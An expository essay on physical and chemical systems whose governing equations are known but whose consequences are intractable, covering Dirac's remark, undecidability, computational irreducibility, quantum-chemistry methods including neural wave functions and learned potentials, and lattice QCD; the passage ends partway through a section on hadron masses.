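# Known governing equations with intractable consequences in physics, chemistry and neural network training

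## Dirac's remark and the gap between a known law and its consequences

A governing equation is an equation or rule that determines how a system changes, given its present state and surroundings. Newton's laws of motion govern the planets, and the Schrödinger equation of quantum mechanics governs the electrons in atoms and molecules. For many systems, scientists know the equation but cannot work out its consequences, because the calculation would take too long or no general method exists. Physicists and chemists have faced this problem for about a century. It has recently become a practical problem for neural networks, the programs behind current artificial intelligence, because their training follows a rule that their builders wrote.

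The best-known statement of the gap comes from the British physicist Paul Dirac. In a paper of 6 April 1929 on systems with many electrons, he wrote that the laws needed for "a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry" were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that applying them exactly leads to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". People who quote the remark tend to leave out the next sentence, in which Dirac called for approximate practical methods of applying quantum mechanics that could explain the main features of complex atomic systems "without too much computation". The rest of the paper contributes to this work by treating the exchange of identical electrons as a coupling between their spins.

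The laws were very new. The older quantum theory had failed totally on helium, an atom with only two electrons (Gottfried, 2010, *P.A.M. Dirac and the Discovery of Quantum Mechanics*). Werner Heisenberg took the decisive step towards the new theory in the summer of 1925, and in 1926 he used it to explain why helium's energy levels fall into two widely separated groups. The electrons repel each other electrically, and a symmetry condition on their joint wave function changes the strength of that repulsion. The theory had therefore passed a test on two electrons less than three years before Dirac extended it to all of chemistry. Nobody could run the same test on a molecule with dozens of electrons, because nobody could solve the equations.

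People often treat three achievements in helium's history as one: finding a law, deriving a consequence from it, and measuring whether the consequence holds. These can happen in a different order, as when spectroscopists measured helium's light long before anyone had the law. But a measurement can test a law only after someone has derived what the law predicts for that case.

Direct simulation, the most literal way to derive a consequence, computes a system's behaviour from its governing equation step by step, with no added model. Some problems need less computation because they contain a small parameter, a number much less than one, and the solution can be expanded in powers of it so that a few terms are enough. For example, Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so an astronomer can write the position of another planet as x = x₀ + εx₁ + ε²x₂ + …, where x₀ is its orbit around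 the Sun alone and ε is about 0.001, and over moderate times can stop after a term or two. A third method is to use an effective theory, a simpler set of laws for large-scale quantities that leaves out most microscopic detail. An engineer can calculate the pressure in a water pipe using density and velocity, without tracking molecules. Physicists call a calculation first-principles only if it uses the governing equation and measured constants, with nothing fitted to the result it predicts.

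### Five ways an exact law can fail to give an answer

Equations can fail to be "soluble", in Dirac's word, in several ways, some much worse than others. The mildest is the lack of a closed formula. Newton could show that two bodies under gravity trace out ellipses or similar simple curves, but three bodies have no such general solution. What counts as a formula is partly a convention, and Zwirn (2023) points out in *Explaining Emergence* that the term has no precise meaning until the permitted operations are listed. Karl Sundman did find an infinite series for the three-body problem in 1912, but it converges far too slowly to be useful. An ordinary laptop can easily compute the motion of three bodies step by step, so the lack of a formula is little obstacle in practice.

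Computation that grows exponentially with size is a far more serious problem. In quantum mechanics, particles generally cannot be described one at a time, and a complete description of N particles with two states each takes 2ᴺ numbers. That is about a thousand for 10 particles, 10¹⁵ for 50, and 10⁹⁰ for 300, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Doubling a computer's memory makes room for only one more particle. Such a problem is called intractable, meaning that it can be solved in principle, but the time or memory required grows too fast with size or accuracy to be practical. However, 2ᴺ is the count for an arbitrary state, and the states that occur in nature may take fewer numbers to describe. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) note in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* that, for a large class of one-dimensional chains, far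 fewer numbers approximate the lowest-energy state well, and algorithms exist whose running time grows only as a power of the chain's length.

Chaos, or sensitivity to initial conditions, limits prediction even when each step takes little computation. In a chaotic system, a small error δ₀ in the starting state grows roughly as δ₀·exp(λt), where λ measures how fast neighbouring paths separate. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately therefore lengthens the forecast only by a fixed amount, (ln 10)/λ. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, which has about 10²⁵ molecules. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the air's temperature and pressure are easy to predict.

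Other laws are exact in form but contain numbers that must be measured because they can't be computed from the equations. The Standard Model, the set of equations for the known particles and all the forces except gravity, has about two dozen such numbers, according to Edge's *A question no longer*. They include those that set the electron's mass.

Finally, some questions have no algorithm that answers them in every case. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proves this for a central question of quantum physics. The spectral gap is the energy difference between a system's lowest state and the next one up, and whether it survives as the system grows without limit determines much of how a material behaves at low temperature. The proof constructs a family of model materials, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each a square grid of quantum particles that interact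 only with their nearest neighbours. The interactions encode a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, with n as its input. Material n has a gap of at least 1 if the machine eventually halts, and no gap if it runs for ever. An algorithm that could always tell whether a material has a gap could therefore also tell whether any program halts on any input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

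The lowest-energy state encodes the computation as a quantum superposition of all its steps. The halting step carries an energy penalty. The penalty from a single computation shrinks to zero as the grid grows, so Cubitt and colleagues used a non-repeating pattern of tiles to place many copies of the computation across the grid, where their penalties add up.

The theorem rules out a single method that decides, for every infinitely large system, whether it has a gap. Physicists have still proved that particular models do or do not have one, and a finite calculation can find the gap of any finite grid. The undecidability may also be fragile. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and two co-authors extended the result to one-dimensional chains in 2020, but Castilla-Castellano and Lucia showed in July 2026 that adding an arbitrarily weak energy term, acting on one particle at a time, makes the question decidable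 for that family. It is then enough to check chains up to a certain length, which depends largely on the strength of the term. It is unclear whether the two-dimensional result is equally fragile, but a comparably simple disturbance seems unlikely to break its much more rigid tile pattern.

### Computational irreducibility

In a large middle ground of cases, a computer can find the answer, but it is unclear whether any method is faster than running the system. In the 1980s, Stephen Wolfram introduced the term "computational irreducibility" for processes whose outcome no method can find much faster than running them. *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) suggested that such processes are common in nature.

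Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered. Rule 254, started from one black cell, fills a widening triangle with black, so anyone can describe its thousandth row without drawing the earlier ones. Rules 30 and 110 look just as simple, but nobody knows how to predict their patterns without working out the rows in between.

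Wolfram reasoned that theorists find shortcuts when their computations are more sophisticated than the physical system's. They can't have this advantage over a system that can act as a universal computer. Suppose we want to know the colour of a certain cell in a cellular automaton after t steps. Writing down t takes about log t digits, and for rule 254, finding the colour takes hardly more work than that. For a universal automaton, the general method is to run all t steps, which takes exponentially longer.

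Rule 110, which is universal, is one of the proved cases. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) adds that many problems about cellular automata belong to a class that computer scientists believe cannot be sped up much, even with many processors working in parallel. Proving universality requires building a working computer out of the system's own patterns. Theorists have done this for several automata, electric circuits, networks of chemical reactions and gases of hard spheres with obstacles. Wolfram granted that these constructions are arcane, and that hard problems would be rare if they arose only there. He conjectured that they also arise in the rest of nature, and pointed to the many systems that scientists study only by simulation. That is fairly weak evidence, since scientists would also rely on simulation if a shortcut existed but nobody had found it yet.

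Universality excludes only an exponentially faster method that works for every starting row. Shortcuts may still exist for particular rows, and modest savings may be possible for all of them. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, proposed a stricter definition of irreducibility, under which every program that computes the nth state must pass through something close to all the earlier states. They proved that no computation of such a process can be faster than simulating it. But nobody has yet shown that any process meets the definition, and Zwirn lists rule 110 among the candidates that still lack a proof.

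Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, asked whether computing the nth cell of Rule 30's central column takes at least on the order of n steps. Direct simulation takes about n² cell updates because the pattern widens as it grows, so even if the answer is yes, a considerably faster method could still exist. The question was still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, the site of an amateur project on the problem.

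It may matter more to working scientists that irreducible detail can be irrelevant to their question. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarser automata that, like effective theories, reproduce the large-scale behaviour of a given automaton without its small-scale detail. They found examples in every class of Wolfram's classification, including among automata that count as irreducible. *Prediction* reports that Rule 110 becomes relatively simple and predictable at the right level of coarseness.

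### Whether knowing the parts gives the whole

Philip Anderson, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, thought the obstacle was more than a shortage of computing power. In *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), he fully accepted the reductionist hypothesis that all matter obeys the same few fundamental laws. But he rejected the constructionist hypothesis that one can start from those laws and rebuild the world. He argued that large collections of particles behave in new ways, and that understanding that behavior takes research as fundamental as any other.

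Anderson's worked example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with one nitrogen atom above three hydrogens. This pyramid and its mirror image are equivalent under the laws of quantum mechanics. A state that never changes must share the symmetry of the laws, so it has to be an equal mixture of the two. Ammonia meets this condition because its nitrogen tunnels through the triangle of hydrogens and back about 3 × 10¹⁰ times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had seen the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride do it, and a sugar molecule from a living organism, with about 40 atoms, keeps its handedness permanently. Physicists call this broken symmetry, because the object lacks the symmetry of the laws that govern it. A theorist who had only the laws would have little reason to start from the lopsided pyramid, and Anderson challenged his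 readers to predict ammonia's behaviour without using that structure.

A later commentary, *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity*, sums up the argument by noting that "obey" and "determine" are not synonyms. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) gives a toy example. It reproduces rule 110, which treats left and right differently, by alternating three trivial rules in space. Each of the three treats left and right the same, so the asymmetry comes entirely from their arrangement.

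Anderson's historical evidence was superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold metals. By his reckoning, physicists had every law they needed for 30 years before they explained it. Laughlin and Pines (2000), in *The Theory of Everything*, extended the argument by considering how exact such effects are. Experimenters use superconductors, and the stepped electrical resistance of thin electron layers in strong magnetic fields, to measure fundamental constants with high precision. The results are exact even though the samples are imperfect, and an approximate calculation that starts from electrons and nuclei cannot yield an exact result. Laughlin (2000), in *Mesoscopic Protection*, called these effects "protected" because they follow from principles of large-scale organisation and hardly depend on microscopic detail. If so, calculating upwards from the particles on a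 bigger computer would not reveal why the effects occur.

Reductionists reply that none of this requires anything beyond the known laws. In *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood*, Sean Carroll (2010) acknowledges that physics has not explained things such as high-temperature superconductivity and consciousness, but he regards them as manifestations of the underlying laws. Similarly, nobody expects weather forecasting to require a new particle. A century ago, some British philosophers held that new forces appear when parts combine in certain ways, but Zwirn finds no one who defends that view today.

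Anderson could agree with all of this, since he had denied only that people can do the construction. The open dispute is over how lasting that inability is, and the favourite examples support both sides. Theorists took 30 years to explain superconductivity, but they did it with the laws they already had, once experiments had shown what there was to explain. Protection also helps with prediction. If large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on most of the detail, then an effective theory of it can be short and accurate, and someone may find it without simulating the particles.

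Neural network training poses the same problem, though here people chose the rule. Researchers know the formula that updates a network's many adjustable numbers, its parameters, at each training step. To learn what the finished network can do, they mostly have to train it, and the largest training runs are very expensive. If training has a good effective theory or a small quantity to expand in, more capable researchers, human or artificial, could replace some of those runs with calculation. If training is more like rule 30, even they would have to complete the run to learn the result.

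## Chemistry from the equations of quantum mechanics

Chemistry was Dirac's own example, and chemists have spent the century since then developing the approximate methods he called for. They start from the electronic Schrödinger equation. Nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons, so chemists usually hold them still at chosen positions and solve for the electrons alone:

HΨ = EΨ, where H = −½ Σᵢ ∇ᵢ² − Σᵢ Σₐ Zₐ/|rᵢ − Rₐ| + Σᵢ<ⱼ 1/|rᵢ − rⱼ|

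Here rᵢ is the position of electron i, and Rₐ and Zₐ are the position and charge of nucleus a, in units that remove the measured constants from the equation. The three terms of H are the electrons' kinetic energy, their attraction to the nuclei and their repulsion from each other. The wave function Ψ gives the probability of finding the electrons in any arrangement, and it changes sign when two electrons swap positions and spins. The lowest possible E is the ground-state energy. A chemist can repeat the calculation for other positions of the nuclei to find a molecule's most stable shape and the energy that a reaction needs or releases.

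Only the repulsion term prevents the equation from splitting into a separate problem for each electron. Because of it, Ψ must be solved for as a function of all the electrons' coordinates at once. Water has 10 electrons and therefore 30 coordinates, so a table of Ψ with ten points along each coordinate would have 10³⁰ entries.

### The configuration count

Chemists use something more economical than a grid. They choose M orbitals, which are functions that each describe a single electron, and distribute the electrons among them. Each way of doing so is a configuration. The exact solution within those orbitals is a weighted sum of all the configurations, and finding the weights means finding the lowest eigenvalue of a matrix with one row per configuration. For a electrons of one spin and b of the other, the number of configurations is

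C(M, a) × C(M, b),

where C(M, a) is the number of ways to choose a things from M. Ten electrons in 20 orbitals, five of each spin, give 15,504² or about 2.4 × 10⁸ configurations, which a desktop computer can handle. Twenty electrons in 40 orbitals give about 7 × 10¹⁷. Benzene has 42 electrons, and at the same two orbitals per electron the count is about 10³⁹. Accurate work needs more orbitals than that. *Ab initio Calculations of Optical Properties of Clusters* (2016) gives the example of two boron atoms, which have only 10 electrons between them but about 10¹² configurations in a standard set of orbitals.

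The largest exact calculation reported by May 2025 was for a single magnesium atom. Shayit, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction*, placed its 12 electrons in 100 relativistic orbitals, which gives 10¹⁵ configurations. One list of weights would have filled 16 petabytes, so they compressed the lists without loss and skipped blocks of configurations that contribute nothing. The calculation took 8.6 hours on 1,500 nodes of a supercomputer. Over the previous 35 years, the record had risen from billions to trillions of configurations, mostly through better hardware. With two orbitals per electron, a thousandfold increase in configurations accommodates about three more electrons.

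### Hartree-Fock and coupled cluster

The oldest practical method, Hartree-Fock, keeps only one configuration and looks for the best orbitals to build it from. The chemist guesses a set of orbitals, works out the average cloud of charge they produce, solves for each electron separately in the field of that cloud, and repeats with the new orbitals until they stop changing. The amount of computation grows formally as the fourth power of the molecule's size N, so a molecule twice as large takes 16 times as much.

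Electrons avoid each other individually as well as on average, but Hartree-Fock leaves out most of the individual avoidance. It recovers more than 99% of water's total energy, but chemistry depends on small differences between large totals. Separating a water molecule into atoms takes about 233 kcal/mol (kilocalories per mole), and Hartree-Fock gives only about 160. Chemists aim for an error of 1 kcal/mol, which they call chemical accuracy. At room temperature, an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold, because the rate depends exponentially on the barrier.

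Coupled cluster theory starts from the Hartree-Fock configuration Φ₀ and corrects it by writing

Ψ = exp(T) Φ₀, with T = T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …

T₁ moves single electrons into empty orbitals, T₂ moves pairs, and so on. Expanding the exponential produces the term ½T₂², which describes two pairs moving at the same time, so the calculation includes many four-electron rearrangements without any new unknowns. The standard version, CCSD(T), solves for the single and double excitations and then estimates the triples by perturbation theory. Its errors are often around 1 kcal/mol, but its computing time grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the molecule multiplies the time by 128.

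This is close to an expansion in a small parameter. It has no single small number like Jupiter's mass in the planetary problem, but the correction to Hartree-Fock is small in most molecules near their resting shape, so a few terms are enough. The expansion can also be checked, since adding quadruples and higher terms leads towards the exact answer. It breaks down when several configurations matter about equally, which happens when a bond stretches and breaks, and in many compounds of metals such as iron and nickel. Chemists call these cases strongly correlated or multireference. *An ab initio foundation model of wavefunctions* (Foster, Schätzle and colleagues, 2025) describes the well-behaved molecules as an island in the space of all chemistry, with a boundary that nobody knows exactly. Outside the island there is no standard method, and specialists often have to tune the calculation for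 each molecule.

### Density functional theory

Most calculations in chemistry and materials science use density functional theory, which works with the electron density ρ(r) instead of the many-electron wave function. The density is the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point, and it depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are.

Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that this loses nothing that matters for the ground state. In the usual case of a single ground state, the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose two genuinely different potentials V and V′, with ground states Ψ and Ψ′ and energies E and E′, had the same density ρ. Ψ′ is not the ground state for V, so its energy there is higher than E, which gives E < E′ + ∫(V − V′)ρ. Swapping the two gives E′ < E + ∫(V′ − V)ρ. Adding these yields E + E′ < E + E′, which is impossible. The density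 therefore fixes the potential, and the potential fixes everything else about the molecule. The ground-state energy is

E₀ = min over ρ of { ∫Vρ + F[ρ] }.

F is a functional, a rule that turns a whole function into one number. It covers the electrons' kinetic energy and the repulsion between them. Neither depends on where the nuclei are, so the same F works for every molecule and material.

The proof shows that F exists but doesn't give a usable formula for it. F[ρ] is defined as the lowest sum of kinetic and repulsion energy among many-electron states with density ρ, so computing it from the definition means searching the same enormous space of states as before.

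In 1965, Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham found a way to make the unknown part small. They imagined electrons that do not repel each other but have the same density as the real ones. The kinetic energy of these imaginary electrons and the ordinary electrostatic repulsion of the charge cloud are both easy to compute, the first from the electrons' orbitals. The rest of the energy goes into one term, the exchange-correlation functional. If chemists knew that term exactly, the method would give exact energies in computing time that grows only as N³.

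Chemists have to approximate the exchange-correlation functional. The simplest approximation gives each point in the molecule the exchange-correlation energy of a uniform gas of electrons at the same density. Better ones also use the slope of the density, and "hybrid" functionals mix in part of the Hartree-Fock energy, which makes computing time grow as the fourth power of the molecule's size. Users now choose among hundreds of functionals. On GMTKN55, a standard benchmark of 55 sets of molecular energies, the popular hybrid B3LYP has a weighted average error of 6.4 kcal/mol, and the best hybrid compared in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has an error of 3.2. Many functionals contain constants that their designers fitted to known energies, so calculations with them are only loosely first-principles. A more elaborate functional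 also isn't always more accurate, whereas there is a known way to improve a coupled cluster calculation.

### What the hardness proofs cover

Schuch and Verstraete (2007) showed in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* that a fully general formula for F that is quick to compute almost certainly doesn't exist. Their result concerns a class of problems called QMA. A quantum computer can quickly check a yes answer to a QMA problem when given the right quantum state as evidence, but computer scientists believe that even a quantum computer can't solve all such problems quickly.

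The proof begins with a grid of interacting spins whose ground-state energy is known to be as hard to find as anything in QMA. Schuch and Verstraete inserted extra spins, each held by a strong local magnetic field, so that the interactions passing through them imitated the original ones. They repeated this to get simpler and simpler models, ending with the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between neighbouring sites and repel each other when they share one. They then showed that electrons obeying the ordinary Schrödinger equation behave this way in a suitable potential. Given a fast, accurate and general way to compute F, an ordinary computer could find the ground-state energy by a well-behaved minimisation over densities. Every problem in QMA would then be easy, and so would every problem in NP, which includes many hard scheduling and logic problems. *Computational Complexity in Electronic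 Structure* (2012) places the evaluation of F itself among the hardest problems in QMA.

Several features of the proof limit what it implies for real molecules. It encodes the hard problem in a magnetic field that varies from site to site, and ordinary molecules have nothing like it. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) noted that nobody had yet proved the same result for electric potentials alone. The proof also requires greater accuracy as the system grows, while chemists are often satisfied with a fixed error. Most importantly, it concerns the worst case. In the same paper as this proof, Schuch and Verstraete proved that Hartree-Fock is NP-complete, meaning that its worst cases are as hard as anything in NP, yet the Hartree-Fock calculations chemists run every day usually converge without difficulty.

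There is also a physical reason to expect real molecules to be easier. If no feasible process can find a material's ground state, cooling the material will probably not reach it either, and chemists would learn little about a real sample from that state. The states chemists do observe may still be hard to calculate. But chemists learned from practice that coupled cluster fails for some strongly correlated molecules. The hardness proofs did not predict which molecules these would be, and they do not rule out better methods for them.

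Quantum computers could help with some of them. A quantum computer can hold the state of N two-state particles in N quantum bits instead of storing 2ᴺ numbers. It can estimate the ground-state energy efficiently if it starts from a state that resembles the true one. Preparing that starting state is the hard step in the worst case. It is easiest when one configuration dominates, but coupled cluster usually works in those cases too, so the likely benefit is in strongly correlated molecules, such as the metal clusters in some enzymes. Up to 2025, experiments on quantum hardware had dealt with small molecules and simplified models that ordinary computers could also handle. The larger calculations require error-corrected machines much more capable than those that existed then.

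### Neural networks as wave functions

Neural networks are now used in these calculations to represent the wave function, the functional, or the forces between atoms. A network that represents the wave function stays closest to the governing equation. It takes the positions of the electrons and returns a value of Ψ. Its training relies on the variational principle, which states that no trial wave function can have an average energy below the true ground-state energy. A program samples electron positions from the current Ψ, computes the average energy, and adjusts the network to lower it. Training requires no measured or precomputed energies, so this counts as a first-principles calculation even though it is also machine learning.

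The amount of computation grows roughly as N⁴ in representative cases, compared with N⁷ for CCSD(T), according to *A Survey of Neural Network Variational Monte Carlo* (2026). But each step requires a lot of computation, which still limits the method in practice. Foster and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, reduced the computation needed for each new molecule by first training one network, Orbformer, on 22,350 molecular structures with up to 24 electrons. This took about 4,640 hours on A100 graphics processors. For a new molecule, they continue the training until the energy settles. The earlier training changes how fast the calculation reaches an answer, but in principle does not change the answer.

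Foster and colleagues tested Orbformer on cases where coupled cluster struggles. In five molecules with up to 48 electrons, they pulled a bond apart and compared energies at 20 points along the way. Orbformer was the only method that consistently reached an accuracy of 1 kcal/mol. No measurements exist for the intermediate points, so the reference energies came from other neural wave functions that take more computation. These agreed within 1 kcal/mol with established energies for the fully broken and unbroken bonds, where simpler methods are reliable, but both networks could still share an error in the middle of the curve. Comparison with experiment is a more independent test. For the Diels-Alder reaction between ethene and butadiene, which has 46 electrons, Orbformer's calculated energy barrier almost exactly matches the measured one if both new bonds form together. If they form one after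 the other, the calculated barrier is about 9.9 kcal/mol too high, which indicates that the reaction does not mainly go that way.

Heavier atoms remain difficult. In *Toward Predictive Hydride Bond Energetics with Neural-Network Wavefunctions* (2026), the calculated energies for lithium and oxygen came within 1 kcal/mol of the reference values, but the energy for nickel was still about 7.5 kcal/mol too high at the end of training. Network size may be less of an obstacle. *NucleoNet* (2026) uses only 100,000 to 130,000 parameters, compared with several hundred thousand to several million in earlier networks, and reports comparable energies for eight small molecules.

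Researchers also want to know beforehand how large a network a given molecule will need. *Neural Scaling Laws Surpass Chemical Accuracy for the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation* (2025) fits the energy error to a power law, E − E₀ = αP^(−β), where P is the number of parameters and α and β are constants obtained by training smaller networks on the molecule. It then uses the fit to estimate the computing time for a target accuracy. So although the Schrödinger equation is known, the practical forecast of computing time comes from extrapolating the results of smaller calculations.

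### Learned functionals and potentials

Skala, from another Microsoft team, is a neural network that approximates the unknown exchange-correlation functional. Luise and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all from coupled cluster calculations or better, and removed molecules from the training data that overlapped with their main tests. Producing these energies took a large amount of computation. The network has only 385,217 parameters, and much of its accuracy comes from letting distant parts of the electron density influence each other, which fast functionals do not allow.

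Skala's current version has a weighted average error of 2.8 kcal/mol on GMTKN55, lower than that of any hybrid in the comparison. On a graphics processor, it takes at most about 30% longer to evaluate than a standard fast functional, while hybrids take three to six times as long as Skala. On a set of 200 energies for breaking small molecules into atoms, its average error is 1.23 kcal/mol overall and 0.92 for the 183 molecules where one electron configuration dominates, which implies about 4.6 for the other 17. The training set had no data on breaking up these strongly correlated molecules, because the coupled cluster methods that produced it are unreliable for them. Skala also does worse than some hybrids on problems where an approximate functional makes an electron repel itself, and it is only about as good as established functionals for transition metals. Its designers expect more data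 to help, and adding more varied chemistry has lowered its error so far, but nobody yet has a way to produce enough accurate data for strongly correlated molecules.

Interatomic potentials leave out the electrons altogether. A potential takes the positions of the nuclei and returns the energy and the forces, so a program can move the atoms step by step under Newton's laws. In the terms of this subject it is an effective theory, and chemists have written such potentials by hand for more than 60 years, including the force fields used for proteins. The newer ones are neural networks trained on density functional calculations. The largest molecular collection of these is OMol25, built by a team led from Meta. Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*, describe more than 100 million calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms,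 covering 83 elements. They took 6.6 billion processor-core hours, or about 750,000 years on a single core. Once trained, a potential costs a small fraction of the calculations it imitates. Its accuracy depends heavily on the question:

| Quantity predicted | Lowest average error among the models tested (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|
| Energy differences between shapes of one molecule | 0.06 |
| Binding energy of a small molecule in a protein pocket | 0.45 |
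| Energy of adding or removing a proton | about 0.5 |
| Energy of molecules drawn more than 6 Å apart | 0.74 |
| Energy of adding or removing an electron | 3.15 |
| Energy gap between spin states | 5.69 |

The largest errors come from changes in the electrons, which a model given only the nuclei, total charge and total spin has to infer. Larger models reduced the errors for spin gaps by only about a quarter, and Levine and colleagues conclude that scale alone will not be enough. Many models are also weak at long distances because they ignore atoms beyond a cutoff of about 6 Å. The error of 0.74 in the table comes from one recent model, and the others had errors between 1.8 and 9.7.

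All these figures measure agreement with the density functional used to make the data, not with nature. That functional was the best hybrid in Skala's comparison, but it still makes errors, and a potential trained on its output learns them. *DFT Accuracy on Crystal Structure Prediction with Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) found OMol25 a poor choice for the forces between molecules in a crystal, because the functional binds molecules too strongly and the collection contains no crystals. The choice of training structures can also cause errors. Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026), in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, describe potentials that underestimated the stiffness of materials because their training data consisted mostly of atoms near their resting positions. Adding distorted structures fixed this. They also report that models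 trained on 400,000 well-chosen structures matched or beat models trained on a collection 250 times larger.

### What chemists still settle in the laboratory

Calculation has largely replaced experiment for finding the energies of small, well-behaved molecules. Chemists trust coupled cluster enough to judge faster methods against it. They still run experiments to learn whether a new catalyst works, how tightly a drug binds, which crystal form a compound will adopt, or what a reaction mixture will produce.

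Part of the reason is that the calculations are not accurate enough. Luise and colleagues note that computer searches for new molecules and materials often send too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail. Errors of a few kcal/mol are enough to explain much of this, because they change predicted rates and binding strengths by factors of tens or hundreds. Crystal forms of the same compound often differ in energy by less than 1 kcal/mol.

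Most of these questions require more than an accurate energy for one arrangement of atoms. How tightly a drug binds in water depends on an average over a vast number of arrangements of the drug, the protein and the surrounding water, each weighted by its probability. Levine and colleagues tested binding energies for fixed structures as a stand-in, because the real quantity would have required a separate sampling procedure for every case. Predicting acidity in solution also requires sampling. Sampling takes millions of energy evaluations or more, which is too many for coupled cluster and usually for density functional theory, so chemists use potentials and accept their errors.

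A calculation also covers only the possibilities that somebody thought to include. Orbformer could compare two routes for the Diels-Alder reaction because chemists had already proposed both. Chemists argued about these routes until recently, even though the reaction is one of the best known in organic chemistry. In a flask, every available reaction proceeds at its own rate, including reactions with solvent or impurities that were left out of the model.

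## Particle masses from the theory of quarks and gluons

Chemists use measured values for the masses of atomic nuclei in their calculations. Physicists can calculate the mass of the simplest nucleus, a single proton, from the equations of quantum chromodynamics (QCD). These equations govern the quarks that make up a proton and the gluons, the carriers of the strong force, that hold them together. Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, points out that the quarks' own masses make up surprisingly little of a person's weight, and that gluons have no mass. About 95% of the mass of protons and neutrons is the energy of the quarks and gluons confined inside them, according to Dürr, Fodor and colleagues (2009), in *Ab-initio Determination of Light Hadron Masses*. Physicists therefore have to calculate that energy to predict a proton's mass.

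QCD generalises the quantum theory of electromagnetism. Quarks carry a label with three values, which physicists call colour. Where electromagnetism has a number for each direction at each point of space-time, QCD has a 3 × 3 matrix A_μ. The strength of the field is

F_μν = ∂_μA_ν − ∂_νA_μ + (A_μA_ν − A_νA_μ).

For ordinary numbers the bracket is zero, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. For matrices it usually does, so the bracket survives, and gluons act on each other as well as on quarks. The whole theory fits on one line:

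L = −(1/2g²) Tr F_μνF_μν + ψ̄[γ_μ(∂_μ + A_μ) + m]ψ.

Here ψ is the quark field, m is the quark's mass and g is the coupling, which sets the strength of the force.

### One theory, with and without a small parameter

In 1973, David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer discovered that the strong force weakens as the energy of a collision rises, a property known as asymptotic freedom. In terms of α = g²/4π, the coupling at energy Q is approximately

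α(Q) = 12π / [(33 − 2n) ln(Q²/Λ²)],

where n is the number of quark types light enough to take part and Λ is a few hundred million electronvolts (MeV). At about 100 times the energy of a proton at rest, α is roughly 0.12. That is a usable small parameter, and theorists predict the results of high-energy collisions from a few terms of an expansion in it. Near the proton's own energy of 938 MeV, α is no longer small and the expansion fails.

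More terms would not help. Solving the formula for Λ gives

Λ = Q exp(−6π / [(33 − 2n) α(Q)]).

If quarks had no mass, the proton's mass would be a fixed number times Λ, which depends on the coupling α through the function exp(−c/α). This function and all its derivatives go to zero as α does, so every coefficient of its expansion in powers of α is zero. The expansion therefore gives a proton mass of zero, however many terms are calculated.

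### How lattice QCD works

Kenneth Wilson published a way round this in 1974. He replaced continuous space-time with a four-dimensional grid, or lattice, with spacing a. The quark fields are defined at the grid's sites, and each link between neighbouring sites has a 3 × 3 matrix. A complete set of link matrices is called a configuration.

In quantum theory, every possible history of the fields contributes to a prediction. With ordinary time, the contributions are complex numbers that largely cancel. Lattice physicists make time imaginary, which turns the contributions into weights exp(−S), where S is the sum of L over the grid. A prediction is then a weighted average over all configurations U:

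⟨O⟩ = Σ O(U) exp(−S(U)) / Σ exp(−S(U)).

This has the same form as an average over the states of a material at a fixed temperature, so physicists could use methods from statistical mechanics.

Nobody can compute the sum term by term. One of the larger lattices Dürr and colleagues used had 48 sites along each direction of space and 64 along time, or about 7 million sites and 28 million links. Each link matrix depends on eight numbers, so the average runs over about 226 million variables. So a program instead generates configurations at random, with probability proportional to their weight, and averages over them. The statistical error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of independent samples, regardless of the number of variables.

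To find the proton's mass, the program places a combination of quarks with the proton's properties on the lattice and measures how strongly it correlates with the same combination a time t later. This correlation, C(t), is a sum of exponentials, one for each state with those properties. The terms for heavier states shrink faster, so C(t) ∝ exp(−Mt) at large t, where M is the proton's mass. The ratio of C at successive time steps then gives M.

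Quarks take up most of the computing time. Ordinary numbers cannot represent quark fields, because quarks obey the same exclusion rule as electrons. Physicists therefore sum over the quark fields by hand, which multiplies each configuration's weight by the determinant of a matrix. On the lattice above, this matrix has about 85 million rows. For years most groups left the determinant out, an approximation called quenching. According to Dürr and colleagues, working out the particle masses thoroughly took almost 20 years even in this simplified theory, and the results matched experiment only to about 10%.

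### The light hadron masses of 2008

The Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal group, which includes Dürr and colleagues, published the first calculation of these masses that included the determinant and controlled every known source of error. The calculation covered twelve light hadrons, which are particles made of quarks.

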